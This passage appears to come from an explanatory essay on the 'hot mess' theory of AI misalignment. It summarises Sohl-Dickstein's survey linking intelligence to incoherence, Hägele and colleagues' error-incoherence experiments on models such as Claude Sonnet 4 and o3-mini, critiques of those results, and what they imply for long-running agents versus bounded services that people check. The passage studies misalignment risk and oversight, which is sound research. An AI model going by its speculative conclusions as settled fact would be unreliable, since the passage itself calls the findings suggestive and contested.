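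A large company is more like a system of services than a unified agent, because most employees do limited jobs and managers combine their work. The record of large companies is therefore somewhat reassuring about services that people still direct, but less so about a unified agent that directs itself. Whether a much more capable system would stay in the middle of Grace's scale depends partly on whether intelligence makes behaviour more consistent.

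### Do smarter things behave more consistently?

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suspected that it does the opposite, and asked 14 scientists he knew to help him test this. Four of them chose 60 entities, which included AI models, non-human living things, well-known people and human organisations. Eleven of the group then each ranked all 60 by either intelligence or coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals explains what an entity does. He didn't tell them what he expected to find.

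Within each category, including organisations, the raters judged the more intelligent entities to be less coherent. A comment on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a later critique of related work, gives Google as a plausible example. The company is much more capable than it was with ten employees, but its parts probably fit together less well.

The survey measured opinions, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. At least one rater ranked every organisation above every individual for intelligence because organisations are made of people, so comparisons between the categories mean little. Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that clever behaviour may only look inconsistent because we don't understand the reasons for it. He describes the study as a pilot and its results as suggestive.

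He also acknowledges that a less coherent system can be more effective. He says that what a system can achieve is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it applies consistently. A company with 100 units of ability that applies 80% of it consistently achieves 80, while a company with 1,000 units that applies only 30% achieves 300. On danger, the critique *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* similarly suggests asking how much influence a system has on the world instead of how coherent it is. People are probably less coherent than ants, but a construction company is more dangerous to an anthill than the anthill is to the company.

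### The "hot mess" experiments

Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, later measured incoherence in AI models instead of relying on opinions. They define "error-incoherence" as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes follow no consistent pattern. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each.

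The clearest result is that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Variance made up a much larger share of the error in attempts that were longer than usual than in shorter ones, although both were about equally accurate.

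The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger ones reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

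A model's error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, can rise even as its answers become more accurate and vary less. Suppose an older model has an error of 0.20, of which 0.08 is variance, and a newer one has an error of 0.05, of which 0.04 is variance. Error-incoherence has risen from 40% to 80%, although both error and variance have fallen. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes this objection and adds that a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. It also points out that the Gemma 3 models became more consistent as they got larger on four of five groups of questions.

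One of the researchers replied that some of their writing had overstated the implications, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would more precisely name what they had measured. In a summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They also say their method needs tasks with a known right answer, which limits what they can learn about open-ended or hidden goals. The models they tested date from 2025, so newer ones may be more reliable on long tasks.

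The finding about length still matters for the choice between designs, because a unified agent that works for months takes a very long series of actions, and small random mistakes can build up unless something corrects them. Short, bounded jobs give people or other programs more chances to check the work, but a unified agent could stop to check its own work or restart from good notes. Neither design can easily average several attempts when an action is irreversible, such as sending money to a supplier. The experiments covered only single models and averages of their answers, so they don't show whether agents that exchange messages would correct each other's random mistakes or pass them on.
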